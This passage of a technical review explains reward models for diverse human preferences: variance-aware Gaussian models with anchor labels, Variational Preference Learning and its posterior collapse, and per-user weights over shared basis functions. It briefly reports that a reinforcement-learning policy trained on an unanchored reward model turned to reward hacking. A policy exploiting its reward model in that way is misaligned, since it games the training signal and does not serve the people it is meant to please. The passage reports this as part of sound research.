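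The mixture correctly predicted 79.1% of choices on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, compared with 78.3% for an earlier multi-expert model and 76.3% for an ordinary reward model. On RPR, where the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, the three models scored 83.2%, 82.2% and 65.9%. Unlike the other two, the ordinary model did not use context labels, which may explain much of its deficit on RPR. The mixture's small lead over the earlier multi-expert model better indicates how much the Gaussians add. The router has no information about the user beyond the context, so it could serve an individual only if the context described that person.

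Zhou and colleagues use the experts' means to capture disagreements between people and call the variance epistemic uncertainty. By this they mean hesitant judgments caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise, which is closer to noise in people's choices than to the model's ignorance. Sun and colleagues say their measure covers both noise and unfamiliar inputs, while Siththaranjan and colleagues say theirs excludes the model's ignorance altogether. The losses don't distinguish between these interpretations, because they all favour a large variance wherever choices are hard to predict from the input, whatever the reason. On prompts unlike any in the training data, the variance head extrapolates, as the reward head does.

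### The same choices from different variances

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, raise the more basic objection that the size of the variance is unidentified, which in statistics means that different values of it fit even unlimited data equally well. In the Gaussian formula, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, because the number cancels. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged, as in ordinary reward models.

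Suppose a reward model predicts a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a formal answer, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a casual answer. The table shows the effect of multiplying all four numbers by 2 or by 10.

| | Original | Times 2 | Times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal answer: mean, standard deviation | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 20, 10 |
| Casual answer: mean, standard deviation | 1, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 10, 5 |
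| Predicted chance of choosing the formal answer | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Mean minus variance, formal | 1 | 0 | −80 |
| Mean minus variance, casual | 0.75 | 1 | −15 |
| 1% quantile, formal | −0.33 | −0.65 | −3.3 |
| 1% quantile, casual | −0.16 | −0.33 | −1.6 |

The formal answer's variance is 1, 4 or 100, and we cannot determine which from comparisons. If a developer penalises uncertainty by subtracting the variance from the mean, the formal answer wins in the first column and loses in the others. Any rule that treats a variance above some fixed threshold as too uncertain has the same problem. The 1% quantile is safer, since it favours the casual answer in every column. The statistic r² and the overlap measure are also unaffected by a common factor, so the objection does not overturn the jailbreak results. The proof also does not cover the variance-attenuated loss that Lee and colleagues proposed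 in 2026, which uses a variance computed from user weights rather than one learned by a head.

The factor can also differ between prompts. People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so it could be 2 for one prompt and 10 for another without changing any predicted choice. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike limits this. A claim that people disagree more about one prompt's answers than about another's therefore depends partly on that tendency. With two answers to a prompt, there is one choice probability to explain but two unknown numbers, even after fixing the zero point and the unit.

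This objection does not strictly apply to Sun and colleagues' formula, because the sigmoid contains noise of a fixed size, which sets a unit, but this constrains the scale only weakly. With a mean gap of 2 and a variance of 4, doubling the means and standard deviations raises the predicted probability from about 78% to 82%, and no larger factor raises it above 84%. The data can determine the scale only through such small differences, and only if people's errors really follow the sigmoid's shape.

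### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to collect some information about answers one at a time. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Together they amount to grading the answer as bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ takes those values, then

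s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Two equations thus determine the two unknowns. In the example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. The formal answer, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, has a 97.7% probability of exceeding 0 and a 50% probability of exceeding 2. Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation leaves the first probability at 97.7% but raises the second to 84%. With only the threshold at 0, the two versions would be indistinguishable. The thresholds need to be reasonably far apart, because otherwise the second label adds little to the first. They also can't be so extreme that nearly every answer falls on the same side.

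Training adds the loss for the grades to the usual loss for comparisons, which uses the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of a majority vote. The network estimates q₁ and q₂ from the grades of similar answers, so no answer needs to be graded many times.

In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the model with anchors estimated both more accurately than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It remained clearly more accurate even when the researchers corrupted 40% of the anchor labels at random. This supports the proof, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated anchors and comparisons came from the same reward distributions.

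The real preference datasets had no such grades, so the researchers generated them with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. In the theory, the variance is meant to describe disagreement among people, but the anchors record how one automatic judge scored each answer. If the judge's scores vary for different reasons than people's do, the anchors set the variance to the wrong size.

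The researchers trained models on four datasets and tested how often they ranked the better answer first on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy was 72.6% for an ordinary reward model, 78.3% for the Gaussian model without anchors, and 80.7% to 83.1% with anchors, depending on the judge. On HelpSteer2 there was almost no gain, with accuracies of 87.1%, 88.2%, and 87.6% to 88.8% in the same order. The largest improvement was with a 1-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, from 48.1% without anchors to 67.0% with Skywork's anchors.

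Better identification may not be the main reason for these gains. Skywork alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and the new model learned partly from Skywork's grades through the anchors, while the baselines did not. An ordinary reward model trained with the same grades would have been a fairer comparison. However, with anchors from the weaker DeepSeek model, which scored 81.7% alone, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 83.1%, so it did more than copy the grades. Fang and colleagues also found that anchors weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and standard deviations. We would expect this if the model had separated quality from disagreement, but the real data include no true variances to check against.

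The anchored models also did better when used to select answers or train a language model. In best-of-N sampling on 500 prompts, a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the answers they chose higher than those the baselines chose. Ranking by a lower quantile improved the choices further. In reinforcement learning, the Gaussian model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, while the anchored versions remained stable. UltraRM-13b gives one score for general quality, so avoiding divisive answers may well raise that score even where a particular user would have preferred one of them.

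## Encoding a user as a distribution, 2024, and the collapse found in 2026

Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, represents each user as a distribution, whereas a variance head describes the spread of an answer's reward. A network takes a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian over a hidden variable that represents their preferences. It can encode a new user in one pass, without further training.

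In 2024 the method far outperformed pooled reward models on simulated users, but later tests found little or no advantage. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced the problem to a training failure in which the network gives every user the same Gaussian.

### From comparisons to a hidden variable

The hidden variable z is a list of 512 numbers when the researchers used the language model GPT-2 and 1,024 when they used Llama 2. The reward model is a network r(x,y,z) that takes z as an extra input. Training determines what each number in z does, whereas each user weight multiplies a particular basis reward function.

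The variational encoder takes a user's reference set and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in z. A pre-trained language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A small network then combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers into one vector per comparison. Finally, an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison, merges these vectors to produce μ and σ.

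Next, the program draws z from the Gaussian and passes it to the reward model with the embedding of an answer the user has not yet judged. It does the same for the alternative answer and puts the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Drawing a random value creates a technical problem. Training works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and one cannot do that through a random draw. The standard solution is the reparameterised sample

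z = μ + σ·ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution that has no parameters to train. Once ε is fixed, raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 changes z by 0.1·ε. The program can therefore work out how to adjust the encoder, even though z is still random.

On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to repeat each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different reference set from the same user. Without this step the encoder did not learn well.

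### The evidence lower bound

Training maximises a quantity with two terms:

E[log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, z)] − β·KL(q ‖ p).

Here q is the encoder's Gaussian for this user, p is the prior, and E is the average over draws of z from q. The first term, the prediction term, is the usual log probability of the user's choice, and it is high if the sampled values of z lead to correct predictions.

The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from the standard normal is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 and positive otherwise. Moving a user's mean away from zero or making her distribution narrower than the prior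 therefore adds to the penalty, and is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that increase. A larger β means that the predictions must improve more.

With β = 1, the sum over a user's choices is called the evidence lower bound. The "evidence" is the log of the average probability of those choices over the prior on z, which takes too much computation to calculate for a large network. The bound equals the evidence minus the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true posterior, so it never exceeds the evidence. If the reward model stays fixed, raising the bound therefore brings the encoder's output closer to the true posterior.

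We can check this with the user who picked the more formal answer all three times, treating her weight on formality as z. The Laplace approximation gave a Gaussian with mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.79. Its prediction term is −1.226 and its penalty is 0.437, so the bound is −1.663. The exact log evidence is −1.660, so this Gaussian is very close to the true posterior.

However, the interpretation as a posterior depends on β. Dividing β by ten has the same effect as counting each choice ten times, so a small β tends to produce distributions that are too narrow for the data. Poddar and colleagues' published settings give β as 0.0001 on one of their language datasets and 0.0 on the other. Without a penalty, training can freely shrink σ whenever randomness in z hurts the predictions. Accuracy on the second dataset can show that the encoder identifies users, but σ there does not measure how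 much remains unknown about them.

### Putting users on one scale

In these experiments, different values of z did produce rewards on very different scales. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to each of a fixed set of alternatives. This is the Borda count again, calculated separately for each user.

Suppose one user's rewards for three answers are 0, 2 and 4, and another's are 0, 20 and 40. For the first user, the answers' average probabilities of beating the other two are 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. For the second, they are almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 1. Converting rewards to these probabilities nearly removes the tenfold difference in scale, along with any information the rewards may have contained about strength of feeling, although comparisons could hardly have established that anyway.

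The researchers tested this rescaling method on simulated robots. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the method led to more successes than the other ways of rescaling. Dividing by the average reward failed badly. Dividing by the largest reward worked fairly well, and it did about as well as the tested method on a task of moving objects. The researchers did not train a language model on the rescaled rewards.

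### Choosing questions with the encoder

The encoder's Gaussian also makes active learning possible. A set of questions is valued by the mutual information between a new user's answers and z, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about z. The program samples many batches of questions and runs the encoder on every pattern of answers to each batch (16 patterns for four questions). It then picks the batch with the highest mutual information, assuming that all patterns are equally likely.

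In the simulated control tasks, robots performed as well with the selected questions as with twice as many random ones. Some random questions are wasted because all users would answer them the same way. The search takes little computation because it runs only once, after training, and every new user gets the same batch of questions. But a user's second question cannot depend on her first answer, as it would in a fully adaptive method. Poddar and colleagues suggested using the technique with language models but tested it only on the control tasks.

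### The results of 2024

Public datasets had few examples of people with clearly opposed preferences, so the researchers made two of their own. In *Pets*, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of simulated user like birds best and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite order. The reference set contains one to four comparisons between dogs and cats, any one of which reveals the user's type.

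The other dataset, *UltraFeedback-P* or UF-P, uses real prompts and chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and always picks the answer that scored higher on it. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has one type for each of the four qualities. The researchers removed pairs of answers on which every type agreed. Reference comparisons came from a fixed pool of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and each user answered a few of them.

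| Accuracy in 2024 (%) | Pooled model | Distributional Preference Learning | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UF-P-2, Llama 2 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The gains on UF-P-2 are large, but the test made them as visible as possible because the two types of user disagree about every pair, so a model that ignores the user can do little better than chance. In a control experiment where all users valued honesty, the personalised model scored 77.2% and the pooled one 77.0%, so adding the encoder did no harm when there was nothing to personalise. The method also beat the baselines in a simulated home, where 100 users ranked five places for a robot to put a bowl.

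To simulate careless users, the researchers reversed some of the choices in the reference sets after training. The method still beat the earlier ones with 25% reversed, and longer reference sets made it more robust. With half reversed, the choices contained no information about the user, and accuracy fell, as expected, to that of the pooled model.

### Later tests

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested Variational Preference Learning on a version of UF-P with 10,000 simulated users, who each judged 8 or 16 pairs. The pairs came from a pool of nearly 26,000, including those on which the user types agreed. On UF-P-2, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and 8 pairs per user, the method scored 61.1% and the pooled model 61.8%. The encoder made almost no difference on the disputed pairs, where it mattered most, with scores of 50.3% and 49.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the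 method scored higher than the pooled model, but by about two points at most.

Choi and colleagues point out that the original experiments drew on a small, fixed set of questions. An encoder can learn what the answer to each of 16 questions reveals, but with 26,000 it has to work this out from the text of answers it may never have seen. This may explain part of the difference. But Kim and Kim used a set of 16 questions and got the same disappointing results, and Lee and colleagues found that the method did worse than a pooled model on another dataset, PersonalLLM.

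Kim and Kim retrained the method with two Llama 3 models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On UF-P-4, the encoder's means drifted to about 0 during training and its variances to about 1, so it returned the prior for every user. Replacing a user's z with random noise from the prior barely changed the predictions. This failure is called posterior collapse. Researchers have known about it for about a decade in variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a few hidden numbers and then try to reconstruct it. Kim and Kim report that they were the first to identify it in preference learning.

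### Why a reward model can ignore the user

Collapse can occur even when an informative z would make the predictions much better. Suppose half of all users have each picked the more formal answer three times, and the other half have each picked the less formal one three times. The encoder can either give each group its own Gaussian, with means of 0.88 and −0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.79, or give everyone the prior. The reward model can either use z as the weight on formality or ignore z. With β = 1, the objective per user is as follows (higher is better).

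| | Encoder distinguishes the groups | Encoder gives everyone the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model uses z | −1.66 | −2.42 |
| Reward model ignores z | −2.52 | −2.08 |

The best outcome is at the top left, but training can get stuck at the bottom right. There, an encoder that starts to distinguish users increases the KL penalty without improving predictions, because the reward model does not use z. A reward model that starts to use z only adds noise to its predictions. Training updates both networks together, so it could in principle leave this point, but the gradients towards the better solution are close to zero nearby.

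Kim and Kim propose two reasons for this collapse. Preferences expressed through long, varied texts are hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, and a strong language model can predict many choices from these alone. On *Pets*, the method scored 99.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.3% with the 8-billion one, whose encoder had collapsed. This fits the idea that a stronger reward model needs z less, though two models are too few to confirm it.

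The datasets' content probably matters too. Kim and Kim's pooled models scored about 62% on UF-P-2. This would be impossible if two equally common types disagreed on every pair, so their version must contain many pairs on which the types agree. A reward model can improve a lot on such pairs without knowing who the user is. In the 2024 version, it could improve only by using z. The KL penalty was also switched off in 2024, so nothing pulled the encoder towards the prior.

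A small penalty does not prevent collapse. Once the reward model ignores z, the prediction term has no effect on the encoder, so even a tiny β will eventually pull the encoder to the prior. With the smaller Llama model on UF-P-2, the encoder collapsed completely at β = 0.0000003, mostly avoided collapse at ten times that value, and largely collapsed at a hundred times that value.

### Counting active units

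Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active units, a measure first used for variational autoencoders. Each of the 1,024 numbers in the encoder's mean counts as active if its variance across users in the test data exceeds 0.005. With 0% active, the encoder outputs nearly the same mean for every user.

On UF-P-4, Variational Preference Learning had 0% active units with both Llama models at all three values of β, so it had in effect become a pooled reward model with an unused encoder. Its accuracy was between 56.9% and 57.3%, while the pooled models scored 57.1% and 57.4%.

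A high count of active units does not prove that personalisation works. On UF-P-2 with the larger model, 91% of the units were active, yet the method scored 62.7% and the pooled model 62.6%. The means differed between users, but these differences did not improve the predictions. The count describes only the encoder's output. Checking whether the reward model benefits from that output requires another test, such as replacing z with noise or with another user's z.

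Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also report collapse in federated learning, where the comparisons stay on each user's device and only model updates and summary statistics go to a central server. They argue that the KL penalty outweighs the prediction term when a device holds little data. To counter collapse, they use a prior built from other users' distributions, a loss that pushes different types of user apart, and a cap on the encoder's variance, which prevents the encoder from matching a broad prior just by widening its Gaussian.

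They trained the system with ten simulated users and tested it on ten more, half of whom wanted helpful answers and half harmless ones. GPT-4o judged the answers of the resulting language models against those of a fixed model. For new users, the plain variational method won 49.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 75.2% on harmlessness, and the improved version won 63.2% and 91.2%. A federated method without personalisation won 47.6% and 78.4%.

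These figures are less informative about collapse than Kim and Kim's. The main evidence that the plain method collapsed is a set of plots of z, and the plain method still clearly beat the unpersonalised one for the training users. The published formula for the improved reward model also adds the same adjustment for a given z whatever the two answers are, so it is hard to see how the adjustment could express a preference for one kind of content over another.

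### The swap test

To distinguish a working encoder from a collapsed one, Kim and Kim reversed every choice in a user's reference set, creating an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. On *Pets*, the working encoder gave this imaginary user nearly the same variances as the original user, but means of the opposite sign. The collapsed encoder returned the same means and variances for both users.

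We would expect this from Bayes' rule. If the user who picked three formal answers had picked the three casual ones instead, her most probable weight would be −0.88 rather than 0.88. Its standard deviation would still be 0.79, since three choices in the other direction are just as much evidence. This symmetry requires a prior centred on zero. If most people liked formality, the prior would shift both estimates towards it, and they would not be mirror images.

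Kim and Kim's own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning, builds this pattern into training in three ways. The simplest is an extra loss on the encoder:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here μ and ℓ are the means and the logarithms of the variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities for the imaginary one. The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is zero if the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that ignores the choices produces the same means for both users, so the first part of its loss is 1 unless those means are close to zero. The number η sets how much the variances count, and was 0.1 in the main experiments.

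Reversing every choice also reverses the ones everybody agrees on, so the imaginary user may prefer answers that no real person would. This does limited damage because the imaginary user only provides a contrast for the encoder, and the reward model never has to predict her choices.

The next change replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. After drawing z from the Gaussian, the program transforms it twice with an inverse autoregressive flow, a network that shifts and stretches each number in z by amounts that depend on the numbers before it. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, which suits a user who may belong to any of four distinct types. Kim and Kim split the flow's input into a part that changes sign when the choices are reversed and a part that stays the same. The first part controls the shifts and the second controls the stretching, which helps preserve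 the mirror-image pattern.

The last change affects how the reward model uses z. The original method placed z next to the answer's embedding, where later layers could easily ignore it. The new method uses z to set a multiplier and an offset for every number in the embedding. Kim and Kim say that this strengthens the influence of z when a user's preferences are clear and weakens it when they are uncertain. But the reward model receives only one sampled value of z, not its variance, so it has to learn any such adjustment indirectly.

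### How much the remedies recovered

The table below gives the results with the same β for both variational methods. The last two columns give the percentage of active units and the accuracy, both on UF-P-4.

| | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-4 active units | UF-P-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B: pooled model | 62.3 | – | 57.1 |
| Llama 3B: Variational Preference Learning | 62.4 | 0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3B: Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.3 | 82 | 61.6 |
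| Llama 8B: pooled model | 62.6 | – | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B: Variational Preference Learning | 62.7 | 0 | 57.1 |
| Llama 8B: Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.7 | 96 | 62.2 |

The gain is between four and five points on UF-P-4 and about one point on UF-P-2. Even perfect knowledge of the user might not add much more. Choi and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of user and gave the system each user's type. These models scored only about 62% on UF-P-4 and 65% to 67% on UF-P-2. Choi and colleagues used different language models and data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the remaining errors come from misjudging the answers rather than misreading the user.

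The flow seems to have been the most important change. With the 8-billion-parameter model on UF-P-4, adding the flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, while neither of the other changes helped on its own. Combining the flow with either of them raised accuracy to about 62.1%, almost the same as using all three. With the smaller model, removing the swap loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, though 79% of the units remained active.

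The new way of using z helped most with unreliable data. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference pairs in UF-P-4, the full method scored 61.4%, compared with 58.1% without the new use of z. This test was harsher than the one in 2024, in which errors appeared only after training.

With only two to four comparisons per user, Swap-guided Preference Learning scored 58.1% on UF-P-4 and the pooled model scored 56.9%, so the gain shrank from more than four points to about one. This is a serious limitation for a method intended to work from a handful of choices, and a reliable measure of uncertainty would be most useful when data is this scarce.

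All these users are artificial. A UF-P user always follows one of GPT-4's scores, and everyone of the same type has identical preferences. A "new" user is therefore a new set of choices by a type the model has already seen many times. Inferring this user's preferences means choosing between two or four possibilities, whereas a real person may care about several qualities at once or about something none of the scores measure. Poddar and colleagues acknowledged that they had no large dataset of diverse people's preferences and that their method relied on a fixed survey. Kim and Kim add that asking people for separate comparisons is a burden, and they hope to infer preferences from ordinary conversation.

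### What collapse does to the variance

A collapsed encoder gives every user a variance of about 1, whether she has made two comparisons or eight, and whether her choices were consistent or erratic. A training method that gives less weight to users with a large variance would then reduce the weight of every user's data equally. Choosing questions by how informative they are would also fail, because every possible pattern of answers leads to the same Gaussian, so all questions appear equally uninformative.

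A posterior equal to the prior normally means that nothing is known about the user, so predictions of her choices should be uncertain too. But if the reward model ignores z, the variance of the posterior has no effect on the predictions, which can be as confident as those of any pooled model. The system may give a user a 90% chance of preferring one answer while its posterior for her is still equal to the prior.

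An encoder that avoids collapse can still produce meaningless variances. Active units are counted from the means alone, so the count would not detect an encoder that placed every user's mean correctly but gave them all the same variance. Such an encoder would also pass the variance half of the swap test perfectly, since a constant does not change when the choices are reversed. A more direct test would check whether the variance falls as the encoder receives two, four and then eight comparisons from the same user, and whether predictions are wrong more often for users with a large variance. Poddar and colleagues found that a simulated robot tidied more accurately when it had more of a user's choices. They attributed this to a narrower posterior, but the improvement they reported was in accuracy.

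## Estimating each user's weights over shared reward functions, 2025

When the encoder collapses, the reward model uses no information about the user. In 2025, three groups built personalised reward models without an encoder. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of K basis reward functions and fitted each user's weights directly to that user's choices. This method gives only a point estimate of each user's weights.

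Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) called their version low-rank reward modelling in *LoRe*. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) called theirs PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto and colleagues called theirs a reward-feature model. The first two groups also tested PAL, a related design that Daiwei Chen and colleagues published in 2024.

### Learning the shared functions

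LoRe fits the basis reward functions and all the training users' weights together, by minimising

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −log σ(w_u·(φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻))),

where n_u is the number of comparisons from user u. This is the usual log loss, averaged within each user and then added up over users. Every user therefore counts equally, and one choice by somebody who made 4 counts 25 times as much as one choice by somebody who made 100. This stops a few prolific users from dominating, but it also gives the most influence per choice to the users whose weights are least certain.

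Each basis function is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model, Skywork, produces for each prompt and answer. With ten basis functions and 1,000 users, training fits about 51,000 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for Variational Preference Learning in the same tests. Barreto and colleagues instead retrained Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, after replacing its single reward output with several, usually 32.

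Fitting weights and functions together is harder than fitting either alone, because the reward depends on their product and training can settle on a poor solution. PReF therefore starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry is 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. Singular value decomposition finds the K patterns across users and K patterns across pairs that together best reproduce this table. PReF uses the patterns across users as starting weights and trains a network to reproduce the patterns across pairs, then refines the weights and the network together using the log loss. Without this start, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

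PReF also adds an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared user weights. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced it partly to deal with the arbitrary scale of the learned functions. The penalty made training more stable, but it does not strictly fix the scale. Because it applies only to the weights, shrinking them and enlarging the functions to match always lowers the penalty without changing the rewards. The final scale still depends on the starting point and the length of training.

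The table is useful only if many people have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants had not, so the researchers had GPT-4o simulate 1,500 of them, using profiles the participants had written. Fifty simulated participants judged each pair, producing about 110,000 judgments, which filled about 3% of the table. LoRe and the reward-feature model need only a record of who made each choice.

PAL describes each user by an ideal point, the location of their perfect answer in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's reward rises as it gets closer to that point. PAL can therefore represent a user who wants moderate formality, whereas a weighted sum with a formality function always favours either more formality or less. All users share a few prototype ideal points, and each user's point is a mixture of them. Barreto and colleagues note that no mixture can represent a user whose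 ideal lies outside the region between the prototypes. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

| | Shared by all users | Fitted for each user | Limits on the weights | Comparisons per new user in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 2 to 50 weighted sums of Skywork's numbers | One weight per function | Non-negative, sum to 1 | About 4, 9 or 50 |
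| PReF | A network with 6 or 8 outputs | One weight per output | L2 penalty | 5 to 40 (simulated), 15 (human) |
| Reward-feature model | Gemma with, usually, 32 outputs | One weight per output | No explicit limit | 1 to 90 |
| PAL | Prototype ideal points and a network that places answers among them | Proportions of each prototype | Non-negative, sum to 1 | About 4 to 50 |

### Fitting a new user's weights

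When a new user arrives, the three 2025 methods freeze the basis functions and fit only her weights, minimising the log loss on her comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem. After very few comparisons, the estimate depends on the limits in the table.

In the earlier worked example, the formal answer scores 2 points higher on formality and 2 points lower on warmth. If a new user picks it once, the weights that make this choice most probable under LoRe's rule are (1, 0), which give her an 88% chance of picking the formal answer next time. After 3 or 30 formal choices in a row, the estimate and the prediction are still the same. The rule prevents infinite weights, but a single choice can move the estimate to the edge of what the rule allows, where more choices of the same kind can't change it.

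An L2 penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² has the same effect as a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/β for each weight, and PReF's estimate is the most probable point of the resulting posterior. With β = 1, the predicted chance that a user chooses the formal answer is 81% after one such choice, 91% after three and 98% after thirty. The estimate therefore depends on the amount of evidence, but PReF does not use any measure of that amount when it scores answers.

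This shrinks a user's weights towards zero rather than towards the average person's weights. A user who has made no choices gets a weight of zero on everything, so the model gives each option in every pair an even chance, including in pairs on which nearly everybody agrees. A prior centred on the training users' average weights would start close to a pooled model's predictions. The strength of the prior is also hard to judge. The published settings give a regularisation weight of 0.02. If that is β for new users, the prior variance is 50, and the user from the three-choice example would get a weight of about 3.7 instead of 0.88. Whether a variance of 50 is large depends on the scale of the learned functions.

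Barreto and colleagues used no explicit penalty for new users. Their program simply stopped after adjusting each user's weights about 384 times.

### Accuracy for new users

Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its proportion of adverbs, and created simulated users who either liked or disliked each one. The model was not given these properties, so it had to learn its own basis functions from the choices of 60 training users. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users. A pooled model predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices correctly.

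| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

With five comparisons or fewer, personalising made the predictions worse than ignoring the user. The researchers point out that poor accuracy is to be expected, because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a few choices. But the pooled model was tested on the same users and did better. A method that kept its estimates close to the average user until it had enough evidence should have lost little or no accuracy with one comparison, and could still have gained with thirty. The jump between five and ten comparisons is oddly large next to the steps on either side. Some of it may come from differences between runs, since the researchers added the three smallest sizes as an extension of the main experiment.

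The same experiment shows why the basis functions should be learned from data that records which user made each choice. Refitting the pooled model's last layer to ten comparisons from each new user gave 62.9% accuracy, practically the same as without refitting. The comparison with the reward-feature model is a little unfair, because the refitted layer has 1,024 weights per user and the reward-feature model has 32. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both since superseded, did about as well as chance when given a user's ten choices in the prompt.

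The reward-feature model scored 61.6% on UF-P-4 with two to eight comparisons per user, while Variational Preference Learning had originally scored 61.5%. The user types had been seen in training and the two test procedures differed slightly, so the results show at most that the simpler reward-feature model did about as well.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. PersonalLLM contains answers scored by ten reward models, and each simulated user's preferences are a random mixture of those models' scores. The Reddit dataset contains 40 real annotators' choices between summaries. In PRISM, fewer than four comparisons were available for fitting each person's weights. The table gives accuracy for unseen users.

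| Accuracy for new users (%) | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | Variational Preference Learning | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

All the PersonalLLM scores are high because each pair consisted of a user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. The most striking result is on PRISM, where LoRe gained ten points from about four choices per person and did equally well for seen users. PAL scored 70.8% for seen users but only 59.0% for new ones. LoRe's gain from so few choices is hard to reconcile with the reward-feature results, although real people may differ in fewer ways than users with 13 independent tastes. Some of the gain may come from better basis functions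 rather than the weights. Bose and colleagues don't report a test that gives every new user the same average weights, which could have separated the two effects. In Lee and colleagues' later tests on PersonalLLM, LoRe, PAL and PReF all predicted new users' choices less accurately than a pooled model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking concise and formal answers. With 5 comparisons from a new user, PReF scored 77%, Variational Preference Learning 78% and PAL 56%. With 20 comparisons, they scored 85%, 80% and 61%. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in one place and a measure of ranking accuracy in another. Bose and colleagues also found that extra comparisons helped Variational Preference Learning and PAL very little. An encoder processes new comparisons the way it learned to during training, while logistic regression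 fits new weights to them.

### PReF's test with people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in scientific fields at Harvard and MIT as volunteers. Each saw 30 prompts, with two answers per prompt, and picked one answer or neither. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the responses to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 pairs had randomly chosen prompts and were used for testing, though the volunteers did not know the purpose had changed.

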